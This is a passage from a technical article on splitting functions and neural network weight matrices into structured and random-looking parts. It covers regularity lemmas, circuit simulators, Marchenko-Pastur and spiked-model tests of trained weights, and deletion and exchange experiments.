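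The proof runs a version of the algorithm in rounds, each with a much finer tolerance than the last. The rounds can remove a total energy of at most 1 from the remainder, so within about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, one must remove no more than $\varepsilon^2$. Everything moved out of the remainder before that round becomes $f_{\text{str}}$, what that round moves out becomes $f_{\text{err}}$, and what is left becomes $f_{\text{psd}}$. The error term is therefore a kind of partial structure rather than noise. It consists of regularities at an intermediate scale that are too weak in total to matter at tolerance $\varepsilon$.

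An object with a clean gap reaches a quiet round early, and its structured part stays small. If an object loses a little energy in every round, $M$ can become enormous, because the bound on $M$ comes from applying $F$ about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, or about 100 times for a tolerance of 0.1. With $F(M) = 2^M$ and a starting value of 1, the first four rounds raise the bound to 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth raises it to a number with 19,729 digits.

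### What regularity costs in graphs

We can use graphs to check whether such bounds are an artefact of the proof. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which Tao derives from the strong structure theorem, guarantees that the vertices of any graph can be divided into a limited number of groups so that nearly every pair of groups is regular. A pair is regular at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if the edge density between any two subsets, one from each group and each containing at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its group, is within $\varepsilon$ of the edge density between the whole groups. The structured part is the table of edge densities between groups.

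The standard proof bounds the number of groups by a tower of twos, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height is a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Timothy Gowers proved that some graphs need a number of groups given by a tower of this kind. *A tight lower bound for Szemerédi's regularity lemma* (2014) showed that the height is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for one version of the lemma, and that the energy argument in the proof cannot give a better bound.

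*A Short Proof of Gowers' Lower Bound for the Regularity Lemma* (Moshkovitz and Shapira, 2013) builds a graph of this kind by adding together equally weak layers. Each layer follows a finer grouping of the vertices than the one before, and eventually the number of groups grows exponentially from layer to layer. A regular partition has to resolve every layer, and, as with the rules of network B, there is no natural place to stop describing them.

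However, the worst case requires a very fine tolerance. In Moshkovitz and Shapira's construction, the thirteenth layer takes the number of groups from about a million to $2^{2068}$, and thirteen layers fit only if the tolerance is below about 7 in a million. The tower bounds rule out a guarantee that every graph can be split into a small number of groups, but they are not evidence that a typical graph, or a trained network, needs anywhere near this many at a tolerance of 0.01.

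*Bounds for graph regularity and removal lemmas* (Conlon and Fox, 2011) discusses a more demanding version, the strong regularity lemma of Alon, Fischer, Krivelevich and Szegedy. It uses a coarse grouping and a finer one inside it. The finer grouping must meet whatever standard of regularity the analyst sets, which can depend on the number of coarse groups, and both groupings must give nearly the same densities. The bound on the number of groups grows as a "wowzer" function, which applies the tower function repeatedly and whose fourth value is a tower of 65,536 twos. Both that paper and *A Wowzer Type Lower Bound for the Strong Regularity Lemma* (2011) prove that growth of this type is unavoidable.

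Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan's weak regularity lemma needs far fewer groups, because it requires only that the table of densities predict the number of edges between any two sets of vertices to within $\varepsilon n^2$, where $n$ is the number of vertices. The number of groups is at most exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$, which Conlon and Fox showed to be the best possible bound. The groups are formed by overlapping about $1/\varepsilon^2$ sets, up to a constant factor, so at a tolerance of 0.1 an analyst can store on the order of 100 sets without listing the groups. The weaker requirement is less useful for small sets, because an error of $\varepsilon n^2$ can exceed the total number of edges between them.

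A graph can have a very short description and still have irregular pairs of groups in every partition of its vertices. Conlon and Fox give the example of the half-graph, which has two rows of vertices, with vertex $i$ in the first row joined to vertex $j$ in the second exactly when $i \le j$. The number of irregular pairs in its partitions grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

### Small circuits as tests

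In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan extended these ideas to arbitrary families of tests, including all circuits up to a given size. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states the circuit version as follows. Let $g$ be any function that assigns each $n$-bit string a probability of outputting 1, however hard $g$ is to compute. For every size $s$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a simulator $h$, a circuit with at most a constant times $s/\varepsilon^2$ logic gates, whose random outputs are nearly indistinguishable from those of $g$ to any circuit of up to $s$ gates. When $h$ replaces $g$, the probability that such a circuit answers "yes", given a random input and the corresponding output, changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

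The construction again uses the energy argument. It starts from a trivial simulator, adds a small multiple of any test that detects a difference, and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) compares the result with the graph lemmas, which replace a complicated graph with a simple one.

The simulator can pass without predicting individual outputs. For example, if $g$ is a huge table of coin flips, a simulator that always gives a probability of one half can pass. An analyst can therefore replace the outputs of $g$ with fresh random draws from $h$, and no small circuit will distinguish the new outputs from the originals with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. This satisfies the exchange criterion for any behaviour that a small circuit can measure from one input and output.

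In this theorem, the simulator is larger than the tests by a factor of 100 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01, up to a constant. Earlier work had shown that a simulator using the tests only as black boxes must call them on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Dwork and Tankala avoid this size gap by letting the size bound $s$ depend on the function $g$. For every $g$ that outputs only 0 or 1, there is some $s$ for which a simulator with at most $s$ gates passes all tests with up to $s^{100}$ gates, at a tolerance of 0.1.

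So every such function has a gap somewhere, meaning that a structured part of a certain size leaves nothing that even much larger tests can detect. But the guarantee only places the gap at some $s$ between $n$ and $n^{10^{300}}$, a range far too wide to be useful for a real network.

The simulator can also be enough for some practical questions. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that if a small circuit can check a property of a yes-or-no function from a few random examples, that property is close to one that depends only on the function's average within each part of a partition of the inputs. The arrangement of outputs within a part then makes no difference, and a circuit of bounded size can sort inputs into the parts. The bound on the number of parts is doubly exponential in the number of examples, so the result is informative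 only when very few examples are enough.

### What carries over to trained networks

Every bounded function, trained or not, has a split of this kind at every tolerance, so finding one in a trained network is no evidence that the network divides cleanly. The stability criterion is more informative, and here it concerns how fast the structured part grows as the tolerance falls. A network whose structured part needs 30 terms at tolerances of both 0.1 and 0.01 meets the criterion over that range, while one whose structured part grows from 100 terms to 10,000 does not.

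The split should also be nearly unique at a given tolerance, and a small structured part doesn't ensure this. Alon, Shapira and Stav note in *Can a Graph Have Distinct Regular Partitions?* that one graph can have very different regular partitions under the standard definition, and prove that they must all be similar under a stronger one. Two analysts who follow the same procedure on one network could likewise end up with different structured parts, so the search is worth repeating with the tests in a different order.

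The theorems apply literally to a network's input-output function once a distribution of inputs is fixed. But the structured part is then a sum of tests, which may not resemble the network's own computation. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If a network misbehaves on one input in a thousand, this changes how often a circuit test outputs "yes" by at most 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.01, the misbehaviour can therefore stay entirely in the remainder.

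For weights, the step to neural networks is only an analogy. The same algorithm can split a weight matrix, but the theorem controls correlations between the matrix's entries and the tests, while the network's output depends on those entries through further matrices and ReLUs. A remainder that passes every test in one layer could still have a large effect on the output, and no theorem here uses the tolerance on the weights to bound that effect.

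Some work applies the energy argument to learned models, but it splits the data, not the network. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks that predict yes-or-no labels. It takes the network with the lowest squared error among all networks with $n$ units and examines the difference between the labels and that network's predictions. For most values of $n$, no test network with $k$ units correlates with this difference above the tolerance, even if the test also receives the prediction as an input. The trained network's predictions therefore act as the structured part of the labels, and its errors act as the remainder.

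If some test correlated with the errors, adding it to the predictor would give a slightly larger network with a noticeably lower loss. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall noticeably only a limited number of times as networks grow. For tests with 98 units and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most 10,000 "unlucky" sizes at which the guarantee may fail. Błasiok and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns the best network of each size and doesn't currently cover stochastic gradient descent.

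*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a similar result for recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Each test is a smaller recurrent network that takes $k$ consecutive tokens as input and is used to distinguish the model's continuations from real text. If a test succeeds by a margin of $a$, it can be used to lower the model's average loss per token by at least $a^2/4k$. With $k = 10$ and a margin of 0.1, the reduction is at least 0.00025.

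Training can therefore stop once a slightly larger model improves the loss by less than this amount. At that point, no test within the size and time limits will succeed by more than the margin. The required model size grows only polynomially with $k$ and doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the bound on the model's running time grows faster than exponentially with $k$. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size, which nobody can guarantee for a real language model.

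## Testing weight matrices against random matrices

Random matrix theory predicts how the singular values and singular vectors of a freshly initialised weight matrix behave, which allows a more precise comparison than a general list of tests for randomness. An analyst can identify the singular values of a trained matrix that fall outside the predicted range, then check whether the singular vectors for the remaining values also look random. The method needs only the weights, but its results depend on how the analyst estimates the noise, and it misses learned directions below a certain strength.

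### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m \le n$ (an analyst can turn a wide matrix on its side). Its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $q = m/n$ for its shape and $s = \sigma\sqrt{n}$ for its noise scale, which is the root-mean-square of its singular values. As the matrix grows, the distribution of its singular values $\nu$ approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law,

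$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi q s^2 \nu}\sqrt{(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = s(1 \pm \sqrt{q}),$$

with nothing outside the range from $\nu_-$ to $\nu_+$. Any distribution of entries with a finite variance leads to the same law.

For a square matrix, the range is 0 to $2s$. The entries of ARC's 256-by-256 matrices start with a variance of $2/256$, so $s$ is about 1.41 and the upper edge is at 2.83. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the range is $0.5s$ to $1.5s$. Because the lower edge is above zero, unusually small singular values can also be outliers.

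### Estimating the noise and setting the threshold

In a trained matrix, the analyst has to estimate $s$ from a mixture of noise and learned structure. The simplest estimate uses the variance of all the entries, which counts the learned structure as noise. If the learned part holds 19% of the matrix's energy, the estimate of $s$ is 11% too high, and so are both edges.

Other methods fit the law to the bulk. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) typically takes the middle 60% of the singular values and finds the $s$ for which the law's predictions at those ranks match them best, so a few outliers have little influence. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve, adds the curves into a smooth density and fits the law to that density by least squares. Thamm and colleagues modify the law by setting its lower edge to the smallest singular value in the data and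 fitting the upper edge and the noise scale separately. The modified law doesn't have to cover the whole spectrum (the full set of singular values), and the fit estimates how much of it the law covers.

The analyst also needs a threshold. The largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates around $\nu_+$, and in roughly one matrix in six it lies above. The Tracy-Widom distribution describes these fluctuations, and a common threshold allows for them:

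$$\nu_{\text{cut}}^2 = s^2\Big[(1+\sqrt{q})^2 + c_\beta\, n^{-2/3} q^{-1/6} (1+\sqrt{q})^{4/3}\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the accepted chance that a purely random matrix produces an outlier, and $c_\beta$ is the corresponding point of the Tracy-Widom distribution. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correction raises the threshold for a 256-by-256 matrix by only about 0.4%. An analyst who tests 168 purely random matrices at this level should still expect about 17 to show an outlier.

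In December 2025, *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* compared BEMA with Gaussian broadening on three kinds of image classifier. In the first layer of a multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits, BEMA found 51 outliers among 1,024 singular values and Gaussian broadening found 47. For the same design trained on small colour photographs, the law fitted less well, and BEMA found 226 outliers and Gaussian broadening found 260. In one layer of another network, BEMA found 138 and Gaussian broadening found 117. In the first fully connected layer of a version of AlexNet, both methods found 10.

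The researchers scored each threshold by estimating how closely the outliers' directions match those of the learned part, and the two methods scored about equally. But the score is a weighted average that gives the least weight to singular values just above the threshold, where the methods disagree. The researchers also chose designs for which earlier tests had rejected heavy-tailed spectra, so the method should work well on them. Even there, the number of outliers can vary by 15% or more with the fitting procedure.

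### Testing the singular vectors

Each singular value has two singular vectors, an input direction and an output direction. In a random matrix these vectors point in random directions, so the $m$ entries of a vector of length 1 should look like draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues check this prediction with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. They then average the p-values over windows of 15 neighbouring vectors. For random vectors the averages fluctuate around 0.5, and consistently small averages suggest that the vectors contain structure from training.

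A second check is the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a normalized vector's $m$ entries. It equals 1 if only one entry is nonzero, $1/m$ if all entries have the same size, and about $3/m$ for a random vector. High values therefore indicate that the vector is concentrated on a few units.

Both checks depend only on the sizes of the entries, not their order. In a wide matrix, a learned direction with equal entries, like (1, 1, 1) in the earlier small example, would fail the Porter-Thomas test, but one that combines all the units with weights that follow a bell curve would pass.

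A third test uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, neighbouring values are rarely very close together. Once the analyst has rescaled the gaps to average 1, a gap $d$ should have density $\frac{\pi d}{2}e^{-\pi d^2/4}$, known as the Wigner surmise. This prediction holds for many kinds of random matrix, so the test doesn't require an estimate of $s$, but a matrix can also pass it when its entries are not independent draws.

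### How strong a learned direction must be

Even with a perfect estimate of $s$, some learned directions leave no outlier. The spiked model shows which ones. It treats the trained matrix as noise plus a few learned directions, each with a strength $t$, which is the singular value that direction would have without the noise. A standard formula recovers $t$ from the observed singular value $\nu$. For a square matrix it is

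$$t = \frac{s}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2}{s^2} - 2 + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\nu^2}{s^2} - 2\Big)^2 - 4}}.$$

To turn it around, write $x = t/s$ and $y = \nu/s$. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives $2x^2 - (y^2 - 2) = \sqrt{(y^2-2)^2 - 4}$. Squaring again and cancelling the common term leaves $x^4 - (y^2 - 2)x^2 + 1 = 0$. Dividing by $x^2$ gives $y^2 = x^2 + 2 + 1/x^2$, which is $(x + 1/x)^2$, and therefore

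$$\nu = t + \frac{s^2}{t}.$$

This sum is smallest at $t = s$, where it equals $2s$, the upper edge of the bulk. A direction produces an outlier if it is stronger than $s$; otherwise, the largest singular value stays at the edge. For a rectangular matrix, the threshold is $s\,q^{1/4}$, or about $0.71s$ when the matrix is four times as long as it is wide.

The theory describes very large matrices, but it gives the correct result even for the three-by-three example. The random part there has $s = 0.37$, so the stronger pattern (strength 3) is well above the limit and the weaker one (strength 0.3) is below it.

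Noise also tilts the singular vectors that are still detectable. For a square matrix, the squared cosine between the observed singular vector and the learned one is $1 - s^2/t^2$, which falls to zero at the detection limit. In simulations with 100-by-200 matrices, *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* found that the general version of this formula was accurate to about 0.001.

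Suppose a large square matrix has learned directions with strengths $3/\sqrt{k}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. When $s = 1$, the 8 directions with $k < 9$ are strong enough to be visible. Reducing $s$ to $0.5$ raises the number visible to 35, those with $k < 36$.

| $k$ | Strength | Singular value, $s = 1$ | Squared cosine, $s = 1$ | Singular value, $s = 0.5$ | Squared cosine, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
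| 1 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 3.08 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 1.00 | no outlier | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.51 | no outlier | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The learned part is identical in both cases, but an analyst who counted outliers would conclude that the quieter matrix had learned four times as much. If there are 100 such directions in all, the hidden ones hold 48% of the learned energy at $s = 1$ and 20% at $s = 0.5$. The last few outliers are also of little use. At $s = 1$, the eighth direction's singular value is less than 0.2% above the edge, so the Tracy-Widom correction would exclude it at width 256, and its singular vector is mostly noise.

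These formulas assume that the learned part has low rank, meaning that the number of learned directions stays fixed as the matrix grows, and that the noise is independent of the learned part. If training changes a sizeable fraction of all directions, the learned part changes the shape of the bulk, and a fitted $s$ may include some of its effect. Thamm and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that learns to copy another network whose weights are random. The weights of a perfect copy pass every test of randomness, although training determined all of them.

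### Martin and Mahoney's phases

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers disputed whether large trained networks fit the spiked model at all. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) compared the squared singular values, $\lambda = \nu^2$, of layers from LeNet5, a digit classifier designed in 1998, and AlexNet, from 2012. In a 2,450-by-500 layer of LeNet5, the Marchenko-Pastur law fitted the bulk very well up to about 3.5. A little of the spectrum extended past that to 5, and clear outliers reached about 25. In a 4,096-by-1,000 layer of AlexNet, they found no good fit and no identifiable edge. A power law, in which the density falls as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ about 2.25, described that spectrum better.

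Martin and Mahoney modelled such spectra with random matrices whose entries are heavy-tailed, so very large entries are far more common than under a normal distribution. They wrote that no size separates signal from noise "even in the theory", because the model has no upper edge. They used the model to represent strong correlations between ordinary-looking weights, and did not claim that the weights themselves follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

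From these observations they built a scheme of "5+1" phases, the last being a failure of training. Their experiment with batch size, run on a reduced version of AlexNet, produced all five main phases:

| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Bulk only | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | Some values just past the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers beyond an intact bulk | 32 |
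| Bulk-decay | The edge begins to blur into a tail | below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | No clear edge | 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many values at zero | reached with an extreme penalty on large weights |

Martin and Mahoney suggest that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data, which averaging over large batches hides. The experiment does not isolate that mechanism. Every network trained at the same learning rate for up to the same number of passes through the data, so a network with batches of 2 could take 250 times as many steps as one with batches of 500. Training accuracy also fell at batch sizes above about 100, which suggests that the networks with the most random-looking spectra had learned less. The experiment does show that training affects whether an architecture has a visible boundary.

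### The evidence for a mostly random matrix

Thamm and colleagues applied the full set of tests to small networks they trained themselves and to published versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, all image classifiers. The gaps between singular values agreed with the Wigner surmise in every layer they tested. A more sensitive measure, how much the number of singular values varies from one stretch of the spectrum to another, also stayed close to the random prediction. In the larger matrices, the few singular vectors that failed the Porter-Thomas test were mainly those with the largest singular values.

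Thamm and colleagues also disputed the power laws. If a tail follows a power law, its estimated exponent should stay the same along the tail. In VGG19 the estimate was about 1 for intermediate values and about 2 for the largest. A formal test rejected the power law, or favoured one with a cutoff, for six of eight spectra. They concluded that a fitted exponent is a useful label for comparing spectra but does not describe a real property of the tail.

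Their own experiments also show how little some of these tests detect. They trained one network in a "lazy" regime, where weights barely move, and in a "rich" regime, where weights move a lot. The gap test gave the same result for both, so passing it reveals little about how much a matrix has learned. In the lazy network, the second hidden layer also passed the Porter-Thomas test and kept an almost unchanged Marchenko-Pastur spectrum. Yet restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the network's accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so training had made a useful change that was too weak to detect against the initial weights. When the researchers subtracted the initial weights and tested the difference, they found a random bulk and a low-rank part. Analysts can detect weaker changes this way if they have the initial weights, but developers of large models seldom publish those initial weights.

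### How far both can be right

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies test different things. Martin and Mahoney tested whether one Marchenko-Pastur curve fits the overall shape of the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues tested individual vectors and the gaps between neighboring values in the spectrum, and their modified curve has to fit only part of it. AlexNet can therefore fail Martin and Mahoney's test and still pass those of Thamm and colleagues.

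The two groups also judged power laws by different standards. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with alternatives such as the exponential and the log-normal, and found that either a plain power law or one with a cutoff fitted best. Such a comparison identifies the best candidate, which may still fit poorly. Thamm and colleagues also tested whether the power law fitted well in absolute terms, and usually it did not.

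The example with strengths $3/\sqrt{k}$ reproduces both sets of findings in one matrix. At $s = 1$ the outliers are at 3.33, 2.59, 2.31, 2.17, 2.09, 2.04, 2.02 and 2.00, so they run into the edge of the bulk without a gap. The number of directions stronger than $t$ follows a power law, about $9/t^2$. An analyst looking for a gap would therefore agree with Martin and Mahoney. But the bulk follows the Marchenko-Pastur law and nearly all its singular vectors look random, so testing the bulk would support Thamm and colleagues.

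Even Martin and Mahoney's model allows for a random-looking bulk. They place nearly all large networks in a class of heavy-tailed matrices whose entries have finite variance, which is enough for the Marchenko-Pastur law to hold in the limit of large matrices if the entries are independent. As such a matrix grows, its largest singular values keep growing past any edge, but they make up a shrinking share of all its singular values. Real layers can be far from this limit, so the whole spectrum may still look heavy-tailed.

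Large image classifiers fail the gap criterion for a clean split, but most of their singular vectors meet the randomness criterion on the tests applied. Researchers still disagree about how much relevant information the bulk contains. Thamm and colleagues infer that most of each matrix holds none, whereas Martin and Mahoney treat the noise in large networks as small. Tests of randomness can't settle this because they give the same results for weak learned directions and pure noise. Experiments that delete singular values address the question more directly.

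### Spectra of language models

The networks in that dispute were image classifiers, most of them already old at the time. Recent studies of transformers find that nearly every weight matrix departs from randomness, by an amount that depends on the matrix's role in the network. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) compared each matrix with a copy whose entries had been shuffled. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so any difference must come from their arrangement. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, 96% of 168 matrices had more of their spectrum beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge than their shuffled copies did. In the even smaller Pythia-70M, all 24 did. These figures measure how often matrices differed from their shuffled copies, not how much of each matrix is structure.

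Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, uses four weight matrices in each layer. The query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix passes on the result. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) compared the same 168 matrices with normally distributed random ones and found that the query and key matrices differed most, while the matrices of the multilayer perceptrons that alternate with attention differed less. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found a similar pattern in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, where query matrices had many large outliers and output matrices stayed much closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

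Staats and colleagues added a test that uses data: they ran text through each model, found the main directions along which a layer's input activations vary, and measured how closely each singular vector lines up with any of them. Vectors with singular values outside the Marchenko-Pastur range lined up much more closely than those with values inside it. In one BERT matrix, whose singular vectors have 768 entries, cosines exceeded 0.5 beyond both ends of that range. The cosine for a random vector would seldom exceed about 0.15.

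An analyst who marks only large outliers may therefore miss learned structure among the smallest singular values. Staats and colleagues estimated the noise from the variance of all the entries, which puts the lower edge too high, so some ordinary small values may fall below it. The alignment with activations is more certain because it doesn't depend on this estimate. In Pythia, the alignment appeared among the largest singular values within the first 1,000 training steps, but among the smallest only late in training.

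Counts of outliers in language models need care because they depend on how the noise variance is estimated. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, examined 11 transformers. In LLaMA-2-7B, where each attention matrix has 4,096 singular values, they counted an average of 1,519 outliers in query matrices and 1,392 in value matrices. They estimated the noise variance of a square matrix as half the median squared singular value. But in a random square matrix that median is only about $0.65s^2$, so the estimate is about a third of the true value. With this estimate and the standard formula for the edge, a random matrix of the same size would show about 1,290 outliers, most of the number reported, and they would hold 72% of its energy. Dewage and colleagues describe their split as a diagnostic proxy and say that the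 part below the threshold is not pure noise.

Another of their findings does not depend on a noise estimate. They flagged rows and columns of unusually large size and checked whether the same positions recurred across layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, one position stood out in the output matrices of all 32 layers. This would almost never happen with independent random matrices, and testing one matrix at a time could not detect it.

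Neither side's description of the tail fully fits transformers. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared power-law and exponential fits for query, key and value matrices to identify those with clearly heavy tails. *Diffract* (2026) followed attention matrices through the pretraining of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their spectra initially had a Marchenko-Pastur shape and had started to form a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens. By 100 billion tokens, they had developed separate outliers and several narrow peaks, which deviate significantly from Martin and Mahoney's models. A heavy tail can therefore be a stage on the way to a more complicated spectrum, although the multilayer perceptron matrices kept a power-law tail.

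*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that trained transformers violate the assumptions of the Marchenko-Pastur law. It still uses the distinction between bulk and tail descriptively, because many layers combine a diffuse interior with a few high-energy directions. It relies mainly on the inverse participation ratio and treats the tail exponent as secondary.

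The singular values also leave out most of what a network has learned, because they measure how much a matrix stretches its principal directions but not which directions those are. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers, 2026) measured the spectra of eleven trained GPT-2-type models and built random initial weights with similar spectral profiles. Models that started from these weights performed no better than models with other initialisations, while reusing the trained weights themselves remained competitive.

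## Testing whether the random-looking part can be removed

Weights that look random can still be important to a network's performance. Tests of randomness examine only the weights, but their effect also depends on the network's inputs and other layers. Signal-plus-noise models of a weight matrix, such as the one in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, assume that the random part holds no predictive information. Checking this assumption requires changing the network and measuring the effect.

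### Deletion, exchange and retraining

In a deletion test, the analyst sets some singular values to zero, rebuilds the matrix and measures how much worse the network performs. In an exchange test, the analyst replaces part of the weights with a fresh random draw. In a retraining test, the analyst deletes part of the network and trains the rest again to see whether the network can learn to do without that part.

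Suppose a singular value $\nu$ has input direction $v$ and output direction $u$, both of length 1. Deleting it changes the layer's output on an input $x$ by

$$-\nu\,(v\cdot x)\,u.$$

The damage therefore depends on the singular value, the size of the input's component along $v$, and how later layers respond to $u$. Only the singular value can be determined from the weights alone. For example, a singular value of 0.1 contributes 5 to the output if the input's component along $v$ is 50, while a singular value of 3 contributes only 0.3 if that component is 0.1.

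Analysts usually delete the smallest singular values first, which can make the random-looking part seem less important than it is. In a large, purely random square matrix, the smallest half of the singular values hold only about 11% of the energy. The smallest tenth hold 0.08%, and the largest tenth hold 31%. A network could therefore use every direction of such a matrix and still lose little performance when the smallest half are deleted.

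### Clean labels and memorised labels

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow ran deletion tests on image classifiers in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. They trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, and shuffled some or all of the labels so that the networks had to memorise the shuffled ones. Every network reached or came close to 100% accuracy on its training data, even when all the labels were random.

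In the first hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron trained on clean labels, about 146 of the 1,024 singular vectors (14.3%) deviated from randomness. They were the ones with singular values above 2.3. A Marchenko-Pastur fit to the same layer put the edge of the bulk at about 2, so the two methods roughly agreed.

The deletion tests supported this boundary when the labels were clean. In one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over the image, the researchers could delete about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy fell sharply. This was probably a large change to the weights, because in a random matrix of the same shape (300 by 3,750), the smallest 90% of the singular values would hold more than 80% of the energy. When all the labels were random, accuracy fell sharply after only about 30% of the singular values were deleted.

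The researchers conclude that memorised labels are stored mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors look random. This makes sense because a list of random labels has no short description, so the weights that store it need not show any pattern. Those weights belong to the remainder by any definition based on description length, but the network can't reproduce its training labels without them.

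Whether removing the random-looking singular values harms a network's performance depends on the behaviour being measured, because memorised wrong labels reduce accuracy on new images. In networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. A filter that also reduced the large singular values, to undo the inflation that noise causes, raised it by up to 6%. With 20% of the labels shuffled, the average gain was about 1%. VGG19, a large published classifier, improved slightly on the images used to choose the filter but not on separate test images.

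The boundary also depends on how long training lasts. When the researchers trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 100, on a different learning-rate schedule, accuracy fell earlier during deletion and filtering no longer helped. They interpret this as information and noise mixing across the spectrum. It would have been hard to tell from test accuracy that the boundary had disappeared. Before any deletion, accuracy was only slightly lower than after 100 passes, at 47.8% against 48.3% with 20% of labels shuffled, and 38.8% against 40.6% with 40% shuffled.

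### Random weights that the network needs

In lazy training, where weights barely move, nearly everything in the matrices looks random. Staats and colleagues compare a lazy image classifier with an ordinary one in an appendix to their transformer study. To make the training lazy, they multiplied the network's final scores by 15 before turning them into probabilities, so that tiny weight changes could fit the data. The lazy network reached 44% test accuracy and the ordinary one 53%. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers barely affected the ordinary network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy.

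In a second experiment, the researchers froze the first two layers of a network at their random initial values and trained only the later ones. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained network of the same shape. They then deleted singular values adding up to 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network still scored 50%, while the one with frozen layers did no better than guessing. So the network depended on the frozen weights even though they held no learned structure.

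*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It considers a layer whose matrix is the sum of a fixed part and independent random entries, and proves that, under certain assumptions, removing the random part probably leaves the network's output, loss and accuracy almost unchanged. Frozen layers consist entirely of the random part, so the same result would imply that they could be deleted completely. Either they violate the assumptions or the error bounds are too loose to be useful there. The problem is probably that the later layers have adapted to these particular random weights, as in the MNIST network.

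### Exchanging old noise for new

A simple exchange fails for the same reason. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, avoid this problem by adjusting each layer to the new draw before it. They treat the incoming weights of each unit as a random draw from a normal distribution. Its covariance, which records how much the weights vary and which ones vary together, comes from the trained network. The exchange then works as follows:

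1. Draw new weights for the first layer from its learned distribution.
2. Find the rotation that best maps the new layer's activations onto the old ones.
3. Rotate the next layer's distribution to match, draw new weights from it, and continue through the network.

This can work because a wide layer's activations depend on the particular draw mainly through a rotation. The similarity between the activations for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is an average over the layer's $n$ units,

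$$\hat k(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x'),$$

where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$. The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so a layer four times as wide has half the error. If two draws give nearly the same similarities for all pairs of inputs, their activations differ by little more than a rotation, which the next layer can undo.

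On the ten-class photographs, a network with redrawn weights reached 85% accuracy, compared with 92% for the trained original. Retraining only the final classifier raised this to 89%. The structured part here is the set of covariances, which have approximately low rank. The rest can be redrawn with a loss of 3 to 7 percentage points in accuracy. Redrawing the weights failed in smaller networks. The experiment also used a special architecture with fixed spatial filters, and Guth and colleagues say that the normal distribution appears too restrictive to model all trained networks.

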